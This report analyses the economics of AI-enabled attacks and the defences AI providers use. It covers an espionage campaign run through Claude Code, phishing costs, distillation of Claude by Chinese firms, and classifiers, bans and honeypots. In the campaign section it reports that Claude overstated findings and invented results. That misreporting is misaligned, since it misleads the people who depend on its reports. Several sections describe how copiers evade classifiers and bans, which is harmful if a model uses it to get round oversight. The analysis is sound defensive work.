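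These figures apply only to undefended networks. AISI notes that its simulations have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the model starts with access to the network. A real company might cut off the attacker's access after the first alarm, preventing the other nine attempts.

### The work that people still did in GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a model replaced some human labour. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

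| Work | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Almost all |
| Mapping the target's network | Nearly all | Little or none |
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes, to review and approve |
| Taking data and sorting it by value | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes, to approve what to take |
| Writing records for the next team | All | None |

Based on the volume and speed of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People did the rest, which was mostly deciding whom to attack, when to move from looking to breaking in, which stolen passwords to use and what to keep. They also built the system that divided the work into tasks, though mainly from free security tools that anyone can download.

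Checking the results was harder to delegate to Claude. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work and "secret" information that was already public. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. People also had to check the results in the browser extension test, where they sorted 19 real flaws from 35 false ones.

The remaining labour limits the saving. If people still do 10 to 20 per cent of the work, an operation that once needed $1 million of labour still needs $100,000 to $200,000, however cheap tokens become. That is a five- to tenfold saving, much less than the hundredfold fall from $5 to 5 cents. It would still let a state attack five to ten times as many targets with the same staff, but a lone professional, whose budget RAND caps at $10,000, couldn't afford the operation. For less experienced groups to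 manage attacks on this scale, as Anthropic expects, models would have to take over more of the checking and decisions.

### Why cheaper tokens don't always mean cheaper attacks

The price of a given quality of output has fallen quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, picked out passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. An analyst might conclude that every attack becomes a hundred times cheaper.

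The price of a tailored phishing email did not fall as tokens became cheaper. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put it at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. A year later, Heiding and colleagues paid 4 cents, but cheaper tokens let them improve the email by including research on the recipient. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same team, had described that research as future work.

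Attackers can benefit from spending much more on hard tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens used in an attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose $10 buys a 50 per cent chance of success and each doubling adds 5 points. A 60 per cent chance then costs $40, and a 70 per cent chance costs $160. An attacker who wants the best available result may spend as much as before, or more, as prices fall.

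Newer models can also need fewer tokens. Xiao and colleagues report that the median number of tokens used in a successful attack on a contract fell by 70.2 per cent over four generations of Claude released within about six months, though a caption in the same post gives 65.8 per cent. Either way, the same budget buys about three times as many successes on contracts that a model can break. But most of the money in their scan went on contracts where the agent found nothing, so an attacker would save more by skipping hopeless contracts than by breaking the vulnerable ones more efficiently.

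The cost of an attack also depends on how much human work it needs. In the browser extension example, a 90 per cent fall in token prices would reduce the total cost only from $1,890 to $1,647. Token prices are a good guide to the cost of a finished job only when, as with the phishing email, a model can do the job alone and nobody has to check whether it succeeded.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

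Cheap attempts may still not lead to much more crime, because making the attempt is only part of the work. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley notes that most people ignore most security advice without regularly coming to harm. He argues that this is because a criminal has to find people worth attacking, get in, and then turn access into money, and getting in is often the easiest step. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley give the example of a dog's name. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open their bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

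AI weakens this example. If a model could research each person for the 5 cents that a tailored phishing email costs, finding a million dogs' names would cost $50,000. At $136 an account, the thief would need to get into 368 accounts to break even, or about one in 2,700. Nobody has measured whether a dog's name works that often.

Herley's mathematics shows more generally how cheap attempts help with finding targets. Let *T* be the break-even success rate and *d* the share of the population who would be profitable victims. The attacker chooses targets by some visible sign, such as a job title or a postcode. When *d* is small, the attack makes money only if

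(share of profitable victims who show the sign) / (share of everyone else who shows it) ≥ *T* / *d*

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim. In the opening example, *T* is 2.5 per cent at $5 an attempt, so the sign has to be 250 times as common among profitable victims as among other people. Herley puts the same ratio for mammograms, after decades of improvement, at only 14.5. At 5 cents an attempt the attacker needs a ratio of only 2.5, which a crude guess might achieve, and at 2 cents the attacker can try everyone without selecting targets.

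Herley classed spear phishing among the attacks that don't scale, because each target needs separate work. Strictly, that is still true, because the thousandth email costs as much as the first. But 5 cents is about a sixtieth of the cost of 34 minutes of work at the Russian wage, and a cost that low deters almost no one. Tailoring also helps attackers avoid filters, which learn to recognise a message sent to millions. The company that supplies the model may notice the attack instead. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the group kept up its attack for so long.

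Cashing out is harder because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore rely on money mules, who receive a stolen transfer and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule can be used only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so Herley thinks this kind of theft is limited by the supply of mules rather than passwords. He cites reports that stolen bank logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

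Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet operate a real bank's website as an intruder would and make a $500 transfer. The model completed the 11 clicks and seven form entries for about $3 in tokens, which suggests that a thief would break even if 0.6 per cent of attempts succeeded. But the bank asks customers to confirm any transfer to a new recipient on a second device, so a thief couldn't have completed the transfer this way. Even without that check, if a money mule costs $300 to recruit and handles two transfers (both invented figures), each transfer costs $150 in mules and $3 in tokens, so free tokens would reduce the thief's costs by only 2 per cent.

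AI helps more with crimes that don't need a money mule. Blackmail victims send the money themselves, and a model that can find a damaging secret in someone's files gives the criminal material for blackmail. A thief who empties a smart contract has the money as soon as the attack works, although it may still need laundering. Cheap queries should increase these crimes first, but the contract scan barely broke even despite having every advantage of this kind.

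Crime figures don't yet show how much has changed. Herley cites old estimates of $10 million a year worldwide for the "stranded traveller" scam, in which a fraudster poses as a friend who needs money abroad, and $97 million for fake antivirus software. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI counts of reported phishing, which rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. They describe this as an increase of over 200 per cent, but it is about 160 per cent. Capable chatbots became widely available only near the end of that period, so they can't explain most of the rise, and a count of complaints doesn't show how much the criminals earned.

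Cheap queries have therefore cut much of the cost of finding and writing to targets, but little of the cost of collecting money from a bank account. Fraud will probably grow most where payments can't be reversed, and a bank may prevent more of it by delaying or confirming unusual transfers than by trying to stop every deceptive email.

### What the same queries are worth to defenders

Defenders can buy model queries too. When Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, it flagged 97.25 per cent of them. If every inbox had a filter with that detection rate, the share of automated emails that led to payment would fall from 1.3 to 0.035 per cent at the middle conversion rate. An email that costs 5 cents and earns $136 when it succeeds breaks even at 0.037 per cent, so the campaign would narrowly lose money. At the highest conversion rate, it would still make money.

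Claude wrongly flagged none of the legitimate emails in the test, but there were only 18 of them. A filter that wrongly blocked up to 15 per cent of legitimate mail could plausibly have had the same result, and no company would tolerate that. An attacker with the same model can also test emails on it and send only those that pass.

The defender is also at a disadvantage because it has to screen everything. Suppose one email in 1,000 is a tailored fraud that would cost the recipient's company an average of $1.72 (1.26 per cent of $136). If screening costs half a cent an email, the company spends $5 to save less than $2. Screening is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.17 cents an email, or if a successful fraud does far more damage than the criminal earns from it. Frauds often do that much damage, and a company can get the screening cost low enough by using a cheaper model for most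 emails and an expensive one for doubtful cases.

Searching for flaws favours defenders over thieves. A developer can check a new smart contract for $1.22, and at the success rate in the scan by Xiao and colleagues, the check is worthwhile if a flaw would cost more than $1,738. A thief needs to make the same $1,738 from each flaw, but also has to find it before other thieves do and get away with the money. For browser extensions, the threshold is $90 in fees per serious flaw, not counting the cost of checking the reports.

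How much each side should spend depends on what it has at stake. Drew Breunig argued in April 2026 that defenders can secure a system only by spending more tokens on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them (summarised in Willison, 2026). AISI's finding about doubling shows when defenders would spend more. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points to the chance of finding a flaw, doubling is worthwhile as long as the current budget is below 5 per cent of what the flaw is worth. A thief who would gain $10,000 should stop doubling at about $500, while a victim who would lose $100,000 should continue to about $5,000. Victims usually lose more than thieves gain, so a single defender has reason to outspend a single thief.

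This advantage shrinks when many customers run the same software. A thief can use one flaw against all of them, and so will search for flaws in proportion to the total they could lose, while each customer considers only its own loss. Several thieves may also be searching at once. But the software's maker has the source code, and a single repair protects every customer who installs it.

Finding a flaw is also only the start of the defender's work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week sprint in which staff used models to search the institute's own systems for faulty settings, and the models were only part of the effort. Small developers may not respond to reports. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the makers of the vulnerable browser extensions, and only one replied and fixed the flaw. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developer of one of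 the two vulnerable contracts in their study. Four days after their agent discovered the flaw, a thief found it independently and took about $1,000.

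## Choosing account and query defences by the cost they impose

Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can often act before a bank or a victim knows anything is wrong. The table lists the provider's main defences in roughly the order they apply to a request. The letters come from the formula for expected return, where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* the chance that one succeeds, *v* the value of a success, *c* the marginal cost, *F* the fixed cost and *p* the chance of being caught.

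| Defence | What it changes for the attacker | What honest users pay | How attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Price of each account, and so *c* | Time and privacy; some can't pass | Pay other people to pass the check |
| Payment checks | Price of each account; *p*, if accounts share a card | Slower sign-up, refused cards | Use stolen or virtual cards |
| Rate limits | *N* for each account | Heavy users have to wait | Spread the work over more accounts |
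| Spending caps and short-lived keys | *v* of a stolen key | Interrupted service, work to renew keys | Take over the whole account |
| Safeguard classifiers | *s*, and the part of *F* spent finding a way past | Wrong refusals, slower or dearer replies | Trial and error, or another model |
| Detection and bans | *c*, through the price of replacement accounts | Loss of service after a mistake | Buy accounts in bulk, mix in ordinary traffic |
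| Hidden reasoning | *v* of each reply | The model's work is harder to check | Try to make the model reveal it, or settle for answers |
| Altered replies | *v* of each reply | Worse answers without warning | Test the quality of replies |
| Shared intelligence | *F* of moving to another provider | One company's mistake can spread to others | Keep accounts at each provider separate |

### Identity and payment checks

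An honest customer usually passes an identity check once, while an attacker who keeps losing accounts has to pass it repeatedly. Suppose the check takes a customer five minutes, worth $5 at $60 an hour, and the customer then sends 10,000 requests. The check costs that customer 0.05 cents a request. Now suppose a copier pays someone $30 to pass the check, about the top price reported for black-market Worldcoin scans, and loses the account after 667 requests. The check costs the copier 4.5 cents a request, 90 times as much.

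A provider can reduce the burden on customers by checking only suspicious accounts. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. In February Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

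Selective checks have their own drawback, because the provider has to watch everyone for warning signs. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that in March Anthropic began looking, without telling users, for Chinese time zones, proxies and links to Chinese AI companies. It withdrew the system after a researcher discovered it. A traveller or privacy-service user could show some of the same signs as someone copying the model.

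Payment details can raise an attacker's chance of being caught. Anthropic found shared payment methods, among other signs of coordination, in DeepSeek's accounts. Attackers adapt by making their accounts look unrelated. According to Anthropic, one Alibaba pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and home internet connections.

A provider could also require a prepaid balance and keep whatever remains when it bans an account. If the balance were $50, a copier banned after 100 short exchanges would have spent $3.50 at the prices assumed earlier. It would lose the other $46.50, or 46.5 cents for each exchange. An honest customer would lose nothing, because they could spend the whole balance. The method fails if the copier uses a stolen card, because the card's owner pays. The provider would also need to refund customers it banned by mistake.

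### Limits on accounts and keys

A rate limit forces an attacker to use more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day per account, the same traffic would need about 30,000 accounts. At an assumed $20 each, the accounts would cost $600,000 instead of $70,000. But if they lasted 30 days, they could send 90 million exchanges, and the $600,000 would add only 0.7 cents to the cost of each exchange.

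A limit is therefore weak unless the provider also finds the abusive accounts quickly. It would also miss Moonshot's relayed requests, which averaged about six a day per account, when honest programmers often need far more. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with use out of proportion to their price. A provider could start new accounts on a low limit and raise it as they age, though a business launching a product would need an exception. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic places usage caps on persistent abusers, which spares most customers.

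Spending caps work against a different attacker, someone using a stolen key. In the earlier example, a reseller paid $500 for a stolen key and needed about $1,350 of usage to break even. If the owner had capped spending at $1,000, the reseller would have taken in $400, spent $30 on running costs and lost $130. Thieves could respond by selling capped keys for less than $370, so caps reduce what they earn without ending the theft.

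Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. Anthropic describes a group of extortionists who stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If that key had expired after a day, they would have lost access about 20 days sooner, unless they could still reach the system that issued new keys.

Key expiry does little against a thief who spends quickly. A reseller that ran up $1 million in three days would spend about $14,000 an hour, so even a key that lasts one hour needs a spending cap. The customer has to automate key renewal and accept that a cap may interrupt service during a genuine rush. These burdens fall on the customer who would otherwise be billed for the theft, which makes caps and short-lived keys easier to justify than measures that burden everyone.

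### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier lowers the attacker's success rate and adds the fixed cost of finding a way past it. That fixed cost matters less when it is spread over more exchanges. If an expert on $100 an hour needed 100 hours to defeat a classifier (both invented figures), the $10,000 would add 0.06 cents to each of 16 million exchanges. If the provider closed the gap after 10,000 exchanges, the same $10,000 would add $1 to each. Against a large campaign, repairing the classifier quickly can matter as much as how strong it was originally.

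Someone who wants help with a single weapon cannot spread the $10,000 over other exchanges, and hiring the expert would mean telling another person about the plan. Such a person is much easier to deter than a company with a large research staff.

A classifier that reads requests and replies can't detect what happens outside them. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving and charging its users. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which providers often disrupt by looking for suspicious accounts.

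Research with both peaceful and harmful uses is harder still. Anthropic found state-supported researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, largely with stated medical aims. Its biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't judge intent in such work, and that a provider should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. The defence then depends on identity checks again, but only for a small group with a strong reason to accept them.

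Classifiers also take computing power. Suppose a thorough classifier costs a fifth as much to run as the model it protects. Using it on every request would add 20 per cent to the provider's computing bill. If a small classifier costing 1 per cent as much as the model screened every request first and passed on only the most suspicious 5 per cent, the added cost would fall to 2 per cent. The two stages would catch less abuse than the thorough classifier alone, because requests that the small classifier misses never reach the thorough one. If each catches 97 per cent of the abuse it examines, and their misses are independent, the pair catches 94 per cent. The Tribune describes Anthropic's new classifier against copying as having two stages.

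### False positives when abuse is rare

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its anti-copying system at less than 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even a rate that low can produce many false alarms, because honest requests vastly outnumber abusive ones. The next table assumes that a provider handles a billion requests a day and that its classifier detects 95 per cent of copying attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of all other requests.

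| Copying attempts a day | Attempts flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.85 million | 997,000 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 285,000 | 1 million | 78% |
| 30,000 | 28,500 | 1 million | 97% |

Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at about three million attempts a day. If attempts then fell by 99 per cent, nearly all the remaining flags would be mistakes, even though the classifier hadn't changed. A provider that judges its defence by the share of flags that are correct would wrongly conclude that the defence was getting worse.

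Wrong refusals matter most in long tasks. If a programming job takes 100 requests and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly refused, 9.5 per cent of jobs will hit at least one refusal. Banning accounts on a single flag would be worse, because at the same error rate an honest customer who sent 667 requests would have a 49 per cent chance of losing the account. Waiting for five flags would cut that chance to 0.06 per cent, and a copier who sent only copying requests would still usually reach five flags within six requests.

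In practice, errors are correlated because they tend to fall on people whose legitimate work resembles abuse, such as researchers who study how models reason. A few honest customers will therefore collect many flags, and they need a person to review their cases. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If one block in 1,000 was a mistake, 11,400 legitimate accounts lost access.

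### What a ban adds to the price

Banning an account forces the copier to buy another, which adds to the cost of every exchange:

*Added cost per exchange* = price of an account / exchanges served before the ban

The table applies this to Anthropic's published counts at an assumed $20 an account. The Alibaba figures are from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and cover 22 April to 5 June 2026.

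| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | 3.0 cents |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 1.7 cents |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 7.5 cents |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 0.7 cents |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 36 cents |

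For the three firms in February, replacing all 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. The estimated bill for the exchanges themselves is $0.56 million to $3.2 million. The extra 3 cents would nearly double the price of a short exchange, which is 3.5 cents, but add only 15 per cent to the price of a long one, which is 20 cents.

The calculation depends on accurate account counts. For example, 3,500 accounts produced Alibaba's traffic on the busiest day, but one of its two main pools alone had more accounts than that. Dividing all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges by 3,500 would therefore overstate the exchanges per account, at 43,000, and understate the added cost, at 0.05 cents.

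Moonshot's 36 cents is probably too high for the opposite reason. Its requests went through a reseller's network, and if those accounts also served other customers, the reseller could spread the cost of replacing them over all that traffic. The Zhipu figure assumes that the 273 accounts carried all 770,609 exchanges, which Anthropic doesn't state outright. All five rows also assume that every account was eventually banned.

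Each account is a small fixed cost that the copier has to recover before the provider bans it. If a reply costs the copier 20 cents and is worth 30 cents, a $20 account pays for itself after 200 replies. The campaign is unprofitable if the provider bans accounts before then. If bans come after 2,000 replies, the price of the account uses up a tenth of the copier's $200 margin.

Whether bans work therefore depends on how quickly the provider makes them. Just Security reports that within hours, other accounts replaced those Anthropic had banned. This shows that copiers keep spare accounts, though the spares may still cost them money. In October, Anthropic said that it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation starts, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account would serve about 71 exchanges in two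 hours, so a $20 replacement would add 28 cents to the cost of each. If the provider also limited new accounts to five exchanges an hour, the account would serve only ten, and the replacement would add $2 to each.

To find attackers' accounts quickly, a provider has to examine accounts together. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) showed that a well-known detector fails against coordinated accounts because it checks each customer separately, and that stricter thresholds would mostly shut out legitimate users. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all at once. A single mistake in that tracing could cut off a whole company of honest customers.

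Charging for blocked requests is a newer way to raise the copier's costs, since free refusals let the copier keep trying. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before replying. If it charges list price for the input alone, a blocked long exchange costs 10 cents. A copier who gets a reply to one request in ten then pays $1.10 per reply, and one who gets a reply to one in 100 pays $10.10. Without the charge for blocked requests, both would pay 20 cents per reply.

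Charging for failed requests would cost honest customers very little on average, since a 0.1 per cent error rate adds at most 0.01 cents to a long request. Those affected may still resent paying for an answer they never received. The charge has no effect on someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner pays for the failed attempts too.

### Hidden reasoning

Providers can also make replies less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and encryption protects the full version. In late summer 2026 Anthropic added a restriction called preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation to expose the reasoning that follows. KultureGeek reports that this applies to accounts opened since 31 August, that older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and that reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 is available only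 to the organisation that made the original request.

Suppose a copier pays 20 cents for each exchange and the reply is worth 30 cents to them. If half of that value comes from the reasoning, hiding the reasoning lowers it to 15 cents, and the copier loses money even if no accounts are banned. If the answer alone is worth 25 cents, copying is still profitable. Hiding the reasoning should work best on difficult problems, where a model trained on the replies learns much more from the intermediate steps than from the final answer.

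Honest customers who see only a summary of the model's reasoning lose a way of checking its work. A programmer who can read the full reasoning may spot a wrong assumption that the summary leaves out. KultureGeek reports that some customers also had to change their software to fit the new rules. Exempting older accounts spares existing customers, but it gives copiers a reason to pay more for accounts opened before the cut-off.

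Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. The measure is the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which The Straits Times reports has fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. This is the largest effect any provider has claimed here, but it relies on Anthropic's own count. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so if copiers switched to a method it hasn't noticed, the count would fall as if the defences had worked. The figure also combines the effects of hiding reasoning, classifiers and bans, and leaves out what copiers still learn from ordinary answers.

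The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the copier pays more per reply. If nine in ten requests now fail, each successful one costs more, especially when the provider charges for failures. If the copier is sending a tenth as many requests, the price of each reply may not have changed. Anthropic would need to publish attempts and successes separately to show which happened.

Anthropic has also given up income. KultureGeek reports that the company turned away business worth trillions of tokens. At the list prices assumed earlier, each trillion would bring in between $5 million (if all input) and $25 million (if all output), but the company saves the cost of computing the replies.

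### Altered replies and honeypots

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering replies to suspected copiers. This makes the replies less useful as training data and, unlike a ban, doesn't reveal that the provider has noticed, so the copier may keep paying for poor data for weeks. But the agencies also say that Chinese companies test replies for signs of such countermeasures, so the copier's only extra cost may be that of checking a sample.

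An honest customer may receive the same altered reply by mistake. A customer who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives flawed code may use it. If an altered reply costs an honest customer $10 on average, and one sent to a copier saves the developer 20 cents, the policy does more good than harm only when at least 98 per cent of altered replies go to copiers. In the false-positive table, only 74 per cent of flags are correct even at the height of a campaign, so a provider would need several independent signs of copying before it altered any replies.

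Even if detection were accurate, an altered reply could reach a customer who had no part in the copying, because Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded customer requests to Claude.

A honeypot, a trap that wastes an attacker's effort, need not give false information. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes one built from 1,500 topics that were true but of little use, such as obsolete medical theories. When a series of questions looked like copying, the system added a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its reply. The copier's program chose its next question partly from subjects in earlier replies, so it kept asking about these topics and spent its budget on them.

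The original model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the copier trained a small Llama model on the answers to 500 questions. Dai and Dong measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the copy gave the same answer as the original. On the medical test MedQA, the honeypot reduced agreement from 62.3 to 54.1 per cent. The next table gives averages over five tests in medicine, finance and law, along with the harm to ordinary users.

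| Defence | Copy's agreement with the original | Harm to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | None |
| Noise added to replies | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| Watermark in replies | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Detection of unusual query patterns | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| An earlier honeypot | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Dai and Dong's honeypot | 37.8% | None measured |

The comparison undervalues watermarks, because their purpose is to identify a copy later. Noise is hard to justify even as a defence against copying. It slightly lowered the average agreement between the copy and the original, but on one of the finance tests the two agreed more often than with no defence.

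The honeypot caused no false alarms in 8,242 ordinary questions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.04 per cent. Those questions came from the same kind of test that Dai and Dong used to measure agreement, so they are a narrow sample of what customers ask. The threshold also had to be chosen carefully. At the most sensitive threshold, the system wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of ordinary questions. One step above the chosen threshold, the system needed 115 questions to recognise the copier, and the copy agreed with the original about as often as it would have with no defence.

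When the copier spread its questions over 20 sessions, agreement dropped by only 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The drop also shrank from 11.3 points at 1,000 questions to 8.1 at 2,000, as the copier began to use up the honeypot's topics. A campaign of 16 million exchanges is thousands of times larger than either test. Dai and Dong also found little effect on copiers whose questions don't depend on earlier replies. Much of the alleged copying of Claude fits that description, such as forwarded customer requests, so this kind of honeypot would probably have done little to stop it.

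### Shared warnings and displacement

A copier blocked by one provider can try another. NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to a different route when one fails. The agencies want providers, cloud companies and resellers of model access to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, some of which helped it identify the campaigns it reported in February. Sharing is useful because copiers use the same suppliers. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so exposing one network can raise costs for all three.

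Sharing also spreads mistakes. If three providers each wrongly banned a different 0.1 per cent of customers and automatically copied one another's bans, 0.3 per cent of customers would lose access to all three. A provider can limit this harm by investigating another company's warning before banning a customer. It can also share details of suspicious networks without passing on what customers wrote.

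Zhipu's attempt to copy cyber skills is the clearest known case of displacement. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Claude Fable and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose protections they judged weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, but they didn't stop Zhipu from collecting similar data elsewhere. Anthropic had no control over the other company's model, but it was selling Opus 4.6 itself.

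A provider's own figures can therefore overstate what its defences achieve. If four-fifths of the copying that Anthropic blocked moved to other providers, a 90 per cent fall on its service would be only an 18 per cent fall overall. KultureGeek points out that the October results don't show whether copiers went elsewhere. Copiers who move still have to adapt to a different model and may learn less from it.

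How much inconvenience honest users should accept also depends on how much copying contributes to the threat. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how large that contribution is before they restrict access. China's commerce ministry rejected the American allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet. While the benefit of restrictions remains uncertain, it makes sense to begin with measures that inconvenience honest customers little, such as fast bans on coordinated accounts and selective identity checks, and to leave altered replies until last.

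People blocked from other kinds of misuse can often turn to an open-weight model instead. A fraudster who needs only a persuasive email can download one that is good enough and use it without any provider seeing. Blocking that fraudster removes a customer and a source of warnings but may prevent very little fraud. Strict checks and frequent refusals are easier to justify for dangerous abilities that no open model yet has, because a person who fails the check can't get the ability elsewhere. That may remain true for only the four to eight months that open models take to catch up.

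## How much to spend on defence, and who should pay

The standard answer to how much a developer should spend on its defences comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Under their assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it expects from a breach.

### The Gordon–Loeb rule

The model covers one company, one set of valuable information and one period. The company knows what a breach would cost and how likely one is with its present defences. It cares only about its average cost, so the risk of ruin carries no extra weight. Each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, and no sum reduces it to zero. The company chooses the spending *z* that minimises

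*Total cost* = *z* + *B*(*z*) × *D*

where *D* is the loss from a breach and *B*(*z*) is the chance of one after the company has spent *z*. Gordon and Loeb solved this for two classes of breach function:

*B*(*z*) = *b* / (1 + *αz*)^*β*  and  *B*(*z*) = *b*^(1 + *αz*)

Here *b* is the chance of a breach with no extra spending, and *α* and *β* describe how effectively spending reduces that chance, with *β* at least 1. Each additional million dollars cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage in the second class, but by a shrinking percentage in the first. In both classes, the best level of spending never exceeds *b* × *D* / *e*, where *e* is about 2.718. For the first class with *β* = 1, the limit is lower, at 25 per cent of the expected loss.

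A developer with a 5 per cent chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $500 million, so the ceiling is about $184 million. The next table uses the second class of function to show how the best budget depends on the price of security.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $82 million | $29 million | $111 million |
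| $50 million | $140 million | $72 million | $212 million |
| $127.5 million | $184 million | $184 million | $368 million |
| $240 million | $127 million | $346 million | $473 million |
| $400 million | $0 | $500 million | $500 million |

The 37 per cent figure is a poor target for a budget, because the developer should spend the full $184 million at only one price of security. It should spend less if security is cheaper, because it can buy enough protection for less, and also if security is more expensive, because each dollar reduces the risk too little. Once halving the risk costs more than $347 million, the developer should spend nothing.

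The ceiling also depends on the estimated 5 per cent chance of theft. If the true chance were 1 per cent, the ceiling would be $37 million, and if it were 20 per cent, it would be $736 million. The public record of thefts is too sparse for a developer to judge which is closer.

### Where the rule fails

The ceiling holds whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the previous dollar or by a smaller one. Protection for model weights may not meet this condition, because expensive chip security achieves little while one unprotected copy of the weights remains. Suppose a $400 million programme cuts the chance of theft from 5 to 0.5 per cent, but has almost no effect until it is complete. If it reduces the expected loss from $500 million to $50 million, it is worth buying even though it costs 80 per cent of the original expected loss.

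The rule also counts only the company's own losses. Suppose the theft would cost other people $30 billion on top of the developer's $10 billion. If halving the risk costs $50 million, the developer will spend $140 million, but spending $240 million would be best for everyone combined. The extra $100 million would prevent $216 million of expected losses, most of them to outsiders. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) notes that Gordon and colleagues extended their model to such cases in 2015 and found that companies spend less than is best for society.

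Finally, Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. This assumption fits floods better than thieves, who may respond to a stronger defence by giving up, trying harder or attacking someone else.

### When the attacker responds to the budget

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, published in October 2026, uses a Stackelberg model, in which one side moves first and the other reacts. The defender moves first, buying faster discovery of its own flaws and faster repair after a break-in. The attacker sees both investments and decides how much effort to put into searching for a flaw. If the defender finds the flaw first, there is no break-in. If the attacker does, it profits until the defender repairs the damage.

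The attacker gives up when

*discovery rate* × *repair rate* ≥ *gain per day* × *search speed* / *cost of effort*

Doubling the speed of repair therefore deters the attacker as much as doubling the speed of discovery, because it halves the time the attacker has to profit. The table shows one example from the paper, in arbitrary units. The repair and discovery rates both start at 1, and an extra unit of repair costs twice as much as an extra unit of discovery. The defender's total cost is its spending plus its expected loss.

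| Attacker's cost of effort | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Defender's total cost | Total cost if it can improve only discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 73% | 4.10 | 6.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 3.71 | 5.73 |
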